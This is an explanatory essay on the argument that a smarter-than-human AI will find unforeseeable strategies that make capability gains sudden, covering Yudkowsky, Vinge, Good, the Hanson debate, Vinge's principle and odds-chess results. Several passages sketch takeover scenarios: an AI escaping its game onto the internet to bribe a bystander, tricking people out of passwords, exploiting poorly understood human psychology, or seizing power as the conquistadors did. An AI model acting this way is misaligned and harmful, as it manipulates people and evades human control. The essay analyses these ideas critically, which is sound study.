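# Unforeseeable capabilities of smarter minds as an argument for sudden gains

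## What the argument says and where it came from

According to the argument from unforeseen strategies, an artificial intelligence (AI) smarter than the people who build it will find strategies and shortcuts that they cannot anticipate, including shortcuts to even smarter minds. Anyone who forecasts the pace of AI only from the causes of progress they already understand will therefore tend to forecast too slow a pace. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the argument its best-known form in a November 2008 blog post, where he called it "magic" and listed it last among five reasons to expect abrupt progress.

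In *Belief in Intelligence*, another blog post of 2008, Yudkowsky imagines a local friend driving him to the airport in a distant city. He does not know the streets and cannot predict which way the friend will go at each junction, yet he is confident that the car will reach the airport. His point is that one can foresee where a capable agent will end up without foreseeing how. With a small addition, the story also works as an example about speed. Suppose the visitor has studied a map of the main roads and worked out a drive of forty minutes. The friend has lived there for years and may know a back road that the map leaves out. The visitor cannot include that road in his estimate, because he does not know it exists. But he does know that the friend is better informed and wants to get there quickly, which is some reason to think that forty minutes is too long.

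### Takeoff, explosion and sudden gains

The argument belongs to a dispute about how long and how smooth AI "takeoff" will be, meaning the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Ajeya Cotra, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, cites the classic definition from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which is the time from artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do any intellectual work a person can) to superintelligence. Because both terms are hard to pin down, Cotra prefers to measure takeoff by progress in the physical world. She asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and spacecraft would make in each calendar year if AI could do all the intellectual work of their scientists and engineers in 2028.

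On the "fast" view, AI that fully automates AI research becomes vastly superhuman within months, and then needs only months, weeks or days to produce technologies that would have taken people centuries. On the "slow" view, AI still improves AI, but the process has to include automating physical work, so it builds up more gradually. Even then, the world becomes unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt the dangers of AI expect no takeoff at all.

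An intelligence explosion is one way a takeoff could happen. AI improves AI, and each improvement makes the next one easier or faster. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) distinguishes this from a general economic speed-up, such as the one in a model by the economist Robin Hanson. In that model, computers run copies of scanned human brains and the world economy doubles in a matter of months, but nobody is smarter than an existing human. The argument from unforeseen strategies concerns the smarter minds that Hanson's model leaves out.

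A gain in capability can also be large without being sudden. A sudden gain rises far above the previous trend within a short time, whereas a large but gradual gain may end up just as high and take long enough for people to watch it and respond. The first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago on December 2, 1942, illustrates the difference. A reaction grows if *k*, the average number of new fissions caused by the neutrons from one fission, is above 1, and dies away if it is below 1. Fermi's pile of uranium and graphite reached a *k* of 1.0006, and the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. When he shut it down after 28 minutes, the intensity had doubled fourteen times, a rise of about 16,000-fold. The growth was this slow only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons come late, from the decay of fission products. Yudkowsky notes that with the same *k* from the prompt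 neutrons alone, the intensity would have doubled every tenth of a second. The same 16,000-fold rise would then have taken less than a second and a half, too little time for anyone to use a control rod.

Whether a gain counts as sudden also depends on what one measures. Cotra points out that even on the fast view, AI capabilities would climb rapidly but smoothly, while physical technology would stay nearly flat and then shoot up. The change in physical technology is closer to what people outside the AI companies would experience.

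### Before 2008

Parts of the argument are much older than Yudkowsky's post. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) attacked the common belief that only what people have put into a machine can come out of it. His evidence was a set of checkers programs that adjusted their play by reviewing past games. After 10 to 20 hours of this, they could beat the people who had programmed them, with tactics that surprised their opponents. The line under the article's title reads, "As machines learn they may develop unforeseen strategies at rates that baffle their programmers." Wiener worried about losing control, since people might not understand what a machine was doing until long after it had finished.

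Five years later the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, supplied the idea of runaway growth. In a 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. He called such a machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. (Yudkowsky's 2013 report quotes the paragraph without this condition.) Good expected the growth to come from improvements in machine design, a known activity, so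 his argument does not depend on capabilities that no one could foresee.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, added unpredictability to the argument. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), presented at a symposium sponsored by NASA, he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event a singularity, "a point where our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He said the first to feel its effect were writers of "hard" science fiction, who work out in detail what technology might do. They had once been able to set their wilder inventions millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations led to something unknowable in the near future, as if there were "an opaque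 wall across the future".

Vinge also had a separate reason to expect much faster progress. Animals can adapt, but often no faster than natural selection, because each trial has to happen in the real world. Humans can run "what ifs" in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. A machine that ran such simulations at far higher speed would open a gap as wide as the one between humans and the lower animals. But Vinge did not think speed was all that mattered. He asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run at high speed, would add up to any human insight. He thought the best guesses about the future would come from considering minds better than ours, whereas many speculations seemed to him to consider only faster ones.

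In his essay, Vinge argues separately that we cannot foresee what smarter minds will be able to do and that progress will be fast. Yudkowsky later used the first claim as a reason to believe the second.

### The debate with Hanson

He did so while arguing with Hanson. In late 2008 the two wrote a long series of blog posts on whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own capabilities very quickly, a prospect they nicknamed "foom". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky was a research fellow, later collected the posts in a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

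Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has a set of tools that can help improve one another. It plans to keep improving them in private until it can suddenly emerge and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. Bursts of mutual improvement do occur, but they usually run out quickly, and by his count no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build better tools for building tools, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. A few years later he had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed without displacing anyone. Hanson argued that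 this happened because most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, in addition to the few key ones. He asked why, if UberTool is not a reasonable scenario, it is reasonable to fear that a small team of AI minds will do the same thing.

Part of Yudkowsky's answer was a list of five "sources of discontinuity", spread over two posts on November 24 and 25. The first post, *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, covers three of them. In a cascade, one development leads to a different one, as farming led to regular trade, which led to records of debt and then to writing. A cycle repeatedly feeds its output back into its input, like the neutrons in Fermi's pile. An insight is a piece of abstract knowledge, such as Newton's calculus, that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve. The next day's post added the last two sources, recursion and magic. In recursion,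 the improvement applies to whatever is doing the improving. Engelbart's mouse did not make Engelbart smarter, but Yudkowsky wrote that if each click had raised his IQ by one point, "we would have had a situation on our hands".

Cascades, cycles, insight and recursion are ways progress can speed up that we can describe, look for in history and sometimes quantify. Yudkowsky illustrates recursion with an optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, working on its own code. If the first pass makes it 20 percent faster, and a faster compiler gets proportionally more optimizing done, the second pass brings the total gain to 24 percent and the third to 24.8. Further passes never bring it above 25 percent. Magic, the claim that there will be mechanisms we have not thought of, can't be quantified this way because it specifies no mechanism.

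### The passage on magic

Yudkowsky begins the passage with the Victorians, who he says would have talked about flying machines or gigantic engines if asked about the future. A very few visionaries might have suggested space travel or computers of the kind Charles Babbage designed, but nobody would have come up with nanotechnology, the engineering of things at the scale of molecules. He adds that if the prophets of 1900 had listed what human civilisation could never do, even in a billion years, people would have done some of those things before the century was out, such as turning lead into gold.

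These surprises are of a familiar kind, and he grants that it has become a cliché to say that we cannot put limits on our great-grandchildren. But they all occurred among humans, and people in the eleventh century had the same sort of brain as people in the twentieth. He then describes a second kind of magic, "the sort of magic that a human gun is to a wolf", or that genetic engineering is to natural selection. A wolf cannot take guns into account at all, which is a different problem from underestimating how far they can shoot.

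Yudkowsky then applies the argument about surprise to the speed of improvement. He calls improving one's own capabilities an instrumental goal, meaning one worth pursuing as a means to other ends. If an intelligence greater than his own is working on that goal, he says, he should expect it to surprise him. The discontinuities, or sudden jumps in capability, that he can imagine "may be dwarfed by the discontinuities that it can imagine". The Victorians failed to foresee inventions of every sort, but this intelligence would be looking specifically for faster ways to become more capable, so the inventions that nobody foresaw would directly affect the pace of improvement.

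He draws a lesson for forecasters from this. If you build a mind smarter than you, and it thinks about how to improve itself quickly and does so faster than you had believed possible, then "you really have no right to complain", because human history alone should have led you to expect "a significant probability of being surprised". He means the kind of surprise a Victorian would feel on learning that there was such a thing as nanotechnology, rather than the kind you would feel on finding that it had arrived 50 percent faster than you expected. The Victorian's forecast would have left out nanotechnology entirely, not just misjudged its timing.

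The claims are more guarded than the name "magic" might suggest. Yudkowsky calls his list of five "somewhat ad-hoc", and he claims a significant probability of surprise, not certainty. In the comments that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint under the post, Hanson disputes what Yudkowsky had said about office computers, recursion and an earlier self-modifying program called EURISKO, but he does not mention magic.

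Yudkowsky returned to the idea in a section of his 2013 report called "Returns on Unknown Unknowns". He calls the comparison with past centuries "important albeit dangerous" and argues that the surprises should favor larger gains, because a rational agent will use the good opportunities it discovers and pass over the bad ones. He also says that his wider case for an intelligence explosion should hold up without this argument, which he expected critics to call impossible to defeat and therefore empty.

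### The argument in four steps

Yudkowsky never set the argument out as premises and a conclusion. Put in that form, it runs as follows:

1. We cannot predict the strategies of an agent smarter than we are.
2. Some of those strategies will rest on facts we do not know.
3. Such strategies will speed up the improvement of AI.
4. Forecasts built from known mechanisms therefore err on the slow side, and the gains may be sudden.

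The visitor in the passenger seat who can't predict the next turn illustrates step 1. The general idea behind this step is called Vinge's principle. It concerns the agent's choices, and it could hold even when both sides have exactly the same information, as two chess players do.

Step 2 adds ignorance of the world. The Victorians could not conceive of nanotechnology because they lacked the necessary physics and chemistry. The wolf is in a worse position, since no amount of explanation would help it. In the airport story, the missing fact is the back road.

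Step 3 is about what a smarter mind would use its unforeseen strategies for. An agent could use them to cure diseases or win at chess without speeding up AI progress. Yudkowsky expects them to speed it up because he thinks greater capability is useful for so many goals that a smarter mind will seek it.

In step 4, "known mechanisms" are causes of AI progress that people already understand and can include in a forecast, such as more computing power or better training methods. The step contains two conclusions, one about the average pace of progress and one about the shape of the curve, and one can be true without the other. If AI improved steadily at twice the forecast rate, the forecast would have been too slow, but there would have been no sudden gain.

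## Why a smarter agent's moves are hard to predict and its success is not

Step 1 is the claim that we cannot predict the strategies of an agent smarter than we are. The standard illustration is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997. If you could predict Deep Blue's move in any position, you could play those moves against Kasparov yourself and do as well as Deep Blue did. Almost nobody can play that well, so almost everybody must be unable to predict Deep Blue's move in at least some positions.

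The general rule is named after Vernor Vinge. Arbital was a website of explanatory articles, and Yudkowsky wrote much of its material on AI. Its article *Vinge's Principle* states that in a domain too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. The rule also applies to the people who build the machine. Deep Blue's programmers knew its code, but if they could have foreseen its every move, it would have played no better than they did.

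The principle allows some moves to be predictable. If Kasparov captures Deep Blue's queen and only one piece can take back, a beginner can guess the reply. The principle requires only that the guesses be wrong often enough to lose games. It also concerns people thinking without a machine's help. A reader who commented on the Arbital article objected that anyone could work through Deep Blue's program on paper and arrive at its next move. That is right in principle, but it would take far more thinking than a person can do. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person who checked one position a second, day and night, would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its thinking. Someone with a second Deep Blue could predict the first one very well without understanding chess.

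### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

People who cannot predict Deep Blue's moves are still confident that it will beat them. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes this state of mind, in which we are unsure of a smarter agent's next action but more confident of the outcome. This can look like a contradiction, because the moves of a chess game determine who wins.

Arbital compares the chess program Deep Blue with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. If a position has 20 legal moves, as the starting position does, and you have no idea which one Deep Blue will play, you give each a probability of 5 percent. This forecast is uninformative but well calibrated, because exactly one of the 20 moves will be played, so moves you gave 5 percent happen 5 percent of the time. RandomBlue picks its move at random using your probabilities, here by rolling a 20-sided die. Your forecast of the next move is therefore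 the same for both players, even though you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

A simplified case shows how both beliefs can be reasonable. Suppose that exactly one of the 20 moves wins and the other 19 lose, and that Deep Blue can tell which is which while you cannot. From where you sit, each move has a 5 percent chance of being the winner. Adding up over the 20 moves gives:

- Chance that Deep Blue wins = 20 × (0.05 that this move is the winner) × (1 that Deep Blue then plays it) = 1
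- Chance that RandomBlue wins = 20 × (0.05 that this move is the winner) × (0.05 that RandomBlue happens to play it) = 0.05

Unlike RandomBlue, Deep Blue chooses its move according to which one wins. If the game requires finding the winning move three times in a row, RandomBlue has a 1 in 8,000 chance of doing so and Deep Blue is still certain to, although at each turn you would still give each possible move a 5 percent chance for either player.

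A reasoner with unlimited computing power could never be in this situation. It would work out every consequence of the rules, see which move wins, and assign all its probability to that move. The rules of chess fit on a page and determine whether each possible position is won, lost or drawn, but no person or machine can compute all of that. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same point with the modern chess program Stockfish 17. A better player knows more than you do about the huge number of possible games, and you can believe this without having that extra knowledge yourself.

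The quality of RandomBlue's play depends on who supplies the probabilities. A grandmaster would assign most of the probability to a few good moves, and a RandomBlue built from those probabilities would beat most amateurs. If the forecaster could predict Deep Blue perfectly, RandomBlue would play exactly as Deep Blue does, which is an instance of Vinge's principle.

Some commenters on *Belief in Intelligence* saw nothing special in being able to predict an agent's success but not its moves. One wrote that nobody can work out a pinball's path off the bumpers, but everybody knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom. Another replied that the odds of each bounce are enough to calculate where the ball ends up, whereas the odds of each of Kasparov's moves are not enough to predict that he will win, because you also have to know that he is trying to. A third commenter offered a closer comparison,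 a thermostat set to 20°C. You can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on, because it comes on whenever the room gets too cold. This seems right, and it makes Vingean uncertainty much less mysterious. It also shows that the prediction depends on the boiler being powerful enough, since a working thermostat will not keep the room at 20°C on a night too cold for the boiler.

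Yudkowsky asks whether a belief about skill has any content if it doesn't help predict a single move. His example is a match between Kasparov and a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell them apart by their moves. To guess either man's next move, he could only look for the best move he can find, so his guess would be the same for both. His belief that Kasparov is better amounts to a prediction that the game will end in one of the many positions that count as a win for Kasparov. The prediction doesn't specify which position, but a draw or a loss would count against it.

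### What a surprising move is evidence of

A surprising move from Deep Blue also means the opposite of one from RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought very unlikely, it has considered the moves you preferred and rated this one above all of them. According to Arbital, the most likely explanation is that the move is better than the best one you had found. If RandomBlue makes the same move, the die has landed on a move you had good reason to think poor, so you should expect to win sooner than you did before.

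An odd move is a sign of intelligence only if the machine is working properly. In the 1997 match, Deep Blue made a move so odd that Kasparov took it for a sign of superior intelligence, but it came from a software error, which the programmers corrected between games. Kasparov "had never considered that it was simply a bug", according to a *Wired* article quoted in Slightly East of New's *The least expected* (2012).

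A mildly surprising move from a strong chess machine suggests a good move, but an extremely surprising one is a reason to check for a malfunction. Suppose the machine malfunctions on one move in a thousand and then picks at random among 20 legal moves. The chance that a malfunction produces any particular move is 1 in 20,000. If you think a working machine would make that move one time in 200, the move is a hundred times likelier to come from skill than from a fault. If you think a working machine would make it one time in two million, a fault is a hundred times likelier. Kasparov had difficulty because he had to judge what a working Deep Blue would never do, and Vinge's principle is a reason to distrust such judgments. An onlooker who lacks the skill to assess the move has to wait for the result.

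### When we can list all the options

A related idea is cognitive uncontainability. An agent has this property, relative to us, when we cannot hold all its possible strategies in mind. Superior intelligence is the usual cause, but Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes another: a program less capable than a person may search a part of the possibilities that people find hard to handle. Its strategies would then surprise us even though they were worse than ours overall. The article adds that most anecdotes about AI programs doing surprising things fit this description. Being surprised by a machine is therefore weak evidence that the machine is smarter than you. (There is also a strong form, in which we would not recognise the strategy as a good one even if someone told us about it, because it rests on facts we lack.)

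Tic-tac-toe is the clearest exception. Anyone who has learned the basic strategy can play it perfectly, so a superintelligence could do no better than draw against them. The same is true of parts of chess, where computers have worked out every position with seven or fewer pieces on the board. Anyone can look up which moves win in these positions, if any do, and no future program will find better moves.

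Whether an agent is uncontainable thus depends partly on the task. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* calls a problem "rich" if adding computing power keeps turning up solutions better than the best one so far. Tic-tac-toe is not rich because people have already explored all of it. A problem is also not rich if it gives the searcher no guidance. The article's example is a single peak, out of computational reach, in the middle of a perfectly flat valley. Guessing a long random password is a similar problem because every wrong guess looks equally wrong, so a very smart guesser would hardly do better than a dull one.

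But these limits hold only while the agent stays inside the game. In Arbital's example, a tic-tac-toe program that found a way onto the internet could offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent in the face. Someone who wants the password could trick its owner into typing it. Games and computers are part of the real world, which is far more complicated than any game, so we can call a domain closed only after asking what else the agent could reach.

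### Yampolskiy's proof

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has tried to turn Vinge's principle into a theorem. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently" predict which specific actions an intelligent system will take to achieve its objectives, even if we know its final goals. He argues by contradiction:

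1. Suppose a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. The person would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person. So the supposition is false.

The proof's conclusion is only that a person cannot consistently predict a smarter machine's decisions, so one wrong prediction is enough to make it true. A person less smart than the machine could foresee 99 of every 100 decisions, and miss the one that mattered, without contradicting the proof. The proof therefore doesn't establish how often we will be wrong, or by how much. The step from predicting the machine to being as smart as it also assumes that the person predicts by thinking, since the owner of a second Deep Blue can predict the first without being good at chess.

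Yampolskiy cites two further results that limit prediction, but they have little to do with intelligence, since both cover many programs that nobody would call smart. Rice's theorem rules out any general method for deciding whether an arbitrary program will show a given kind of behavior. Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility is that some processes are so complex that the only way to learn what they will do is to run them. Yampolskiy also cites Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, who found that some irreducible processes become predictable when one follows only their large-scale patterns.

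He grants that his result does not rule out statistical predictions that are better than random, which is the point that matters most for forecasting. In chess, Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, built a model that gives the probability of each move based on the player's rating and how good the move is compared with the alternatives. These probabilities can be used to calculate how often a player of a given strength should agree with a computer's first choice. Regan notes in *Scoping the Mind With Turing's Chess Machine* that agreement on a clear standout move means much less than agreement when many moves are nearly equal. His task is easier than predicting a smarter agent, since he uses a strong engine to predict weaker humans. But where one option is obviously far better than the rest, even a weaker predictor can expect a smarter agent to take it.

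Yampolskiy suggests, as a simple heuristic, that a predictor's surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence between the predictor and the agent. The heuristic can't hold everywhere, because in tic-tac-toe the predictor will be surprised very little however wide the gap is.

Arbital explicitly rejects the view that we can know nothing about smarter minds, and nothing above supports it. If we found a well-designed alien machine with pipes of hard metal and superconducting cables, we could guess that the pipes were meant to keep their shape and the cables to carry power, without knowing what the machine was for. Yampolskiy collects similar examples. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in a reply to Vinge, predicted that a superintelligence would spread into space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and that several competing ones would behave in some respects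 as we would expect from economics. The physicist Michael Nielsen thought it "ridiculous" to claim that no useful predictions were possible, and proposed starting with whatever the laws of physics exclude. These predictions concern where a smarter agent will end up and what it cannot do. Apart from Bostrom's prediction about expansion into space, they give no speeds or dates, which a forecast of takeoff needs.

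### How much skill can make up for

In the airport story, Yudkowsky says the visitor has to know that the driver wants the visitor to catch the flight, can plan a route, and knows the city. A road to the airport also has to be open, because a better driver doesn't help if the only bridge is down.

Odds chess can measure how much this matters. The stronger player starts without one of its pieces, in a position that loses against correct play. Textbooks usually count a knight as worth three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine. For decades it seemed obvious that a master with an extra rook would beat any opponent, human or machine.

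Special versions of Leela Chess Zero, a free chess engine that evaluates positions with a neural network, have the best results at these handicaps. Komodo Dragon, an earlier engine, won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10 in three matches against grandmasters in which it started without one of its knights. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024), a network trained for such games later beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman by 14 wins to 2, with 2 draws.

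Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the public odds bots on his home computers, has reported most of the results since. Kaufman (2025), in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, reports that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, scored 12.5 percent in 16 games with an extra knight. Each player had three minutes for the game plus two seconds a move, a common blitz format. Other players from the world's top 50 had scored 4 percent in 80 games, without a win. Nakamura then took an extra rook and lost again. Kaufman writes in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura had expected the larger handicap to make more of a difference.

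Classical chess, in which each player has an hour or more, is harder for the machine. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) covers an event on November 29, 2025, at which club players and masters had 90 minutes a game, an extra rook, and prize money for wins and draws. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, a computer chess forum discussion, gives the result of a slow match against a grandmaster.

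| Leela plays without | Opponent | Pace | Leela wins | Draws | Leela losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Nakamura | Blitz | 13 | 2 | 1 |
| Knight | Lenderman | 15 minutes plus 10 seconds a move | 14 | 2 | 2 |
| Knight | Benjamin | Classical | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Rook | Nakamura | Blitz | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | Mostly blitz | 39 | 11 | 9 |
| Rook | Jerusalem players, average rating 2166 | Classical | 18 | 8 | 5 |

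The samples are small, the bots improved between matches, and many of the Jerusalem players were teenagers who were probably stronger than their ratings. But the effect of time is large. Leela Chess Zero's estimate from the rook games is that people play about 600 rating points better in classical chess than in blitz. A player rated 600 points above an opponent would normally score about 97 percent. The estimated rating a person needs for an even match in classical chess is about 2400 with an extra rook, the level of an international master (one title below grandmaster), and about 2600 with an extra knight. The best players are rated well above 2600, so they should beat the machine in classical chess if they start with an extra knight.

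The handicap can be larger in fast games. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* described the project's new queen-odds bot as a challenge for lower-rated players. By late 2025, a person had to be nearly as strong as an international master to break even with it in blitz. According to *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, the grandmaster Nikita Petrov won 21 games, lost 79 and drew 15 while playing Black with an extra queen.

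The latest figures are from March 2026, when Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player who could outscore Leela over 30 consecutive blitz games in which the bot gave up its queen for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that the bot scored over 86 percent in the first 300 games against masters. Kaufman then allowed a slightly slower pace of three minutes plus one second a move, and after several days Jeffery Xiong won the prize with a total score of 20 to 14. Nobody else managed an even score. Kaufman is sure that the bot's results would worsen noticeably with each extra minute.

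To win from a lost position, the bot needs its opponents to make mistakes, and its makers built it to bring them about. As Kaufman explains in *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, the networks train against a program that imitates a fallible human master or grandmaster. Sadler, an English grandmaster who has written about these games, observes that playing the best moves matters much less than keeping up the tension, and that the bot often gives up a couple of extra pawns to do so. In such games a surprising move may be bad by the standards of perfect play and still be the best practical chance against a human. In Jerusalem the bot kept the positions so complicated that people eventually overlooked something. All five human wins came from players with an accuracy of at least 97 percent, as measured by a stronger engine. Some players who scored above 90 percent still lost.

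The bot would lose from these positions every time against an opponent who never erred. It wins because human opponents in a hurry make mistakes it can exploit, and it wins less often when they have time to think. So even when we know that an agent is far more skilled than its opponent, we can be confident it will win only if a win is available. People tend to underestimate how often a win is available, as Nakamura did with his extra rook. Whether an AI trying to improve itself is in a similarly winnable position depends on how many improvements there are to find, which its skill at chess or anything else does not determine.

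## Solutions that depend on facts nobody yet knows

Step 2 of the argument is that some of a smarter agent's strategies will rest on facts we do not know. We would not understand why such a strategy works even if we saw it in advance. This makes the case harder than chess, where a player who loses to Deep Blue can go over the game with a stronger player and see why the winning move worked, because both sides knew all the rules from the start.

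Suppose someone had asked a tenth-century builder how to keep a house cool. He would have understood the problem and might have cleverly suggested building somewhere colder or leading a stream through the living room. He would not have suggested an air conditioner, or expected one to work even if he had been shown the exact blueprint. An air conditioner compresses a vapor, which makes it hot, and lets it lose that heat outdoors, where it turns to liquid. The liquid then passes into a part with lower pressure, where it evaporates, becomes very cold and takes up heat from the room. The builder did not know how pressure affects temperature, or that electricity could drive a compressor.

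This is called strong cognitive uncontainability. An agent has it, relative to us, if some of its good strategies would look unpromising to us even after we heard them described exactly, unless we also learned some further fact. After studying the design, the builder still thinks the box is unlikely to cool the house. He changes his mind only when he learns about pressure and temperature, or sees the machine running. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) explains what he means by "magic" with the example of an air conditioner shown to people of the thirteenth century. In 2008 he had used the word more loosely, for any mechanism that nobody had thought of.

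A forecaster who has merely failed to think of a good route can ask more people and make a longer list. A longer list would not help the tenth-century builder. Even if he listed every possible arrangement of metal and pipes, he would reject the air conditioner because he would not know the facts that explain why it works.

### Why expect such strategies from AI

One reason people expect AI to find strategies of this kind is that many fields are still partly unknown. Yudkowsky's main example is the human mind. He cites optical illusions, hypnosis, psychosis and the afterimages left by bright lights to show how poorly we understand it, and he thinks a person facing a superintelligence in that field should expect to lose to a strategy without being able to explain why it worked. This reason does not depend on new physics. The brain presumably obeys known physical laws, but nobody can work out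 from those laws what a given sentence or image will do to a person.

The other reason is historical. People in the tenth century could not have judged many of the best twentieth-century solutions to their problems. Earlier generations also wrongly thought they had found the final laws of nature, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if our generation were the first to be right.

According to Quirk's *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, Yudkowsky and Soares's best guess in their 2025 book is that a superintelligence would attack with "weird technology" that people did not know the rules allowed. They compare this to "the Aztecs facing down guns" and imagine someone teaching an ancient blacksmith to build a refrigerator. Quirk thinks the chapter is strong but worries that readers will get stuck on how implausible one invention seems and forget that only one of many routes has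 to work. Quirk is less convinced by the book's assumption that an AI will invent new options for itself as it gets smarter, which would take a leap of creativity. AI systems have since made discoveries that surprised specialists, so this doubt is now weaker.

The refrigerator is a good example of strong uncontainability, but the Aztecs are a mixed one, because much of the conquest came from improved versions of familiar things and much from a cause that neither side understood. A speaker in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* says that Spanish armor helped the invaders greatly in battle and in politics, although it was only "similar but better" than what the Aztecs had. Smallpox and other European diseases killed far more people than Spanish weapons did, but the Spanish didn't plan this. The speaker concludes that an AI could gain an extreme military advantage from better guns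 and better coordination, without anything as new as microscopic robots. If so, people who fear a sudden shift in power can make their case without step 2. The guns are the only part of the Aztec example that supports step 2.

### What past surprises are evidence of

The historical reason is that people kept ruling out things that later happened, so we are probably doing the same. According to Lawfare, the 2025 book argues that aircraft, nuclear weapons and rockets once seemed unattainable, although physics permitted them. Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Recursion Magic* gives nanotechnology and turning lead into gold as examples.

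A commenter on the post quoted another case. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the Second World War, said that so many people had played out the war with Japan in war games, in so many ways, that nothing in it was a surprise except the kamikaze attacks towards the end. The case fits the induction, since years of war games had missed a whole tactic. But the games had covered everything else, and the kamikaze attacks did not change who won.

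Forecasters have also expected many advances that did not come. *AGI Ruin* itself quotes the plan for a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, whose organizers thought that a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language, form concepts and improve themselves. Machines took more than sixty years to learn to use language well. In 1965, Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Enthusiasts for nuclear power in the 1950s promised energy too cheap to meter, and in the 1970s and 1980s others had similarly high hopes for space colonies.

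A few people got it right. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) gives the example of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who argued in 1903 that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before one first got there. His equation is:

speed gained = exhaust speed × ln(mass with fuel ÷ mass without fuel)

Staying in orbit takes a speed of about 8 kilometers a second. If the exhaust leaves at 4 kilometers a second, roughly what liquid hydrogen and oxygen can manage, the logarithm of the mass ratio has to be 2, so the fueled rocket must weigh about 7 times as much as the empty one. If the exhaust leaves at 1 kilometer a second, which is generous for gunpowder, the logarithm has to be 8 and the ratio is about 3,000, so the rocket would have to be 99.97 percent gunpowder, which nobody can build. Tsiolkovsky could therefore see that liquid hydrogen and oxygen could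 work and gunpowder could not, long before anyone had the engines. Epoch AI's other example is the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who was about 19 years early in proposing that three satellites in fixed positions above the equator could relay radio, television and telephone signals around the world.

Whether an achievement counts as unforeseeable depends on whose expectations are used. The public of 1903 thought rockets were unattainable, but Tsiolkovsky worked them out decades ahead. Turning lead into gold raises the same problem, since alchemists expected it for centuries and it would have surprised only the scientists who came after them.

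This suggests that both sides chose their examples after the fact. Epoch AI admits this about its own examples, and grants that the record might look much less favorable if we could see all the failed attempts. One reader of Yudkowsky's post complained that we are bad at telling which seemingly impossible feats will succeed, and that crackpots cite the same history to defend their ideas. A fair test would start with everything that well-informed people ruled out in, say, 1900, and count how much of it has happened. It would also count how much of what they confidently expected has not happened. Neither Yudkowsky nor Epoch AI offers such a count.

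How much the selection matters depends on the conclusion. Hand-picked examples are enough to support the claim that another century's worth of discoveries would include at least one big surprise, because that requires only one example from each past century. But to claim that a particular barrier will fall, or that surprises will make AI progress faster on average, we need to know how often surprises happen and in which direction, and examples picked for being surprising can't show us that. Step 2 needs only the modest claim, and history supports it well, but Steps 3 and 4 need the stronger one.

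Past surprises also took whole societies a long time to produce. It took roughly a thousand years of experiments to get from the builder's time to the air conditioner. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, notes that inventors spent centuries trying to build flying machines, even though birds proved that flight was possible.

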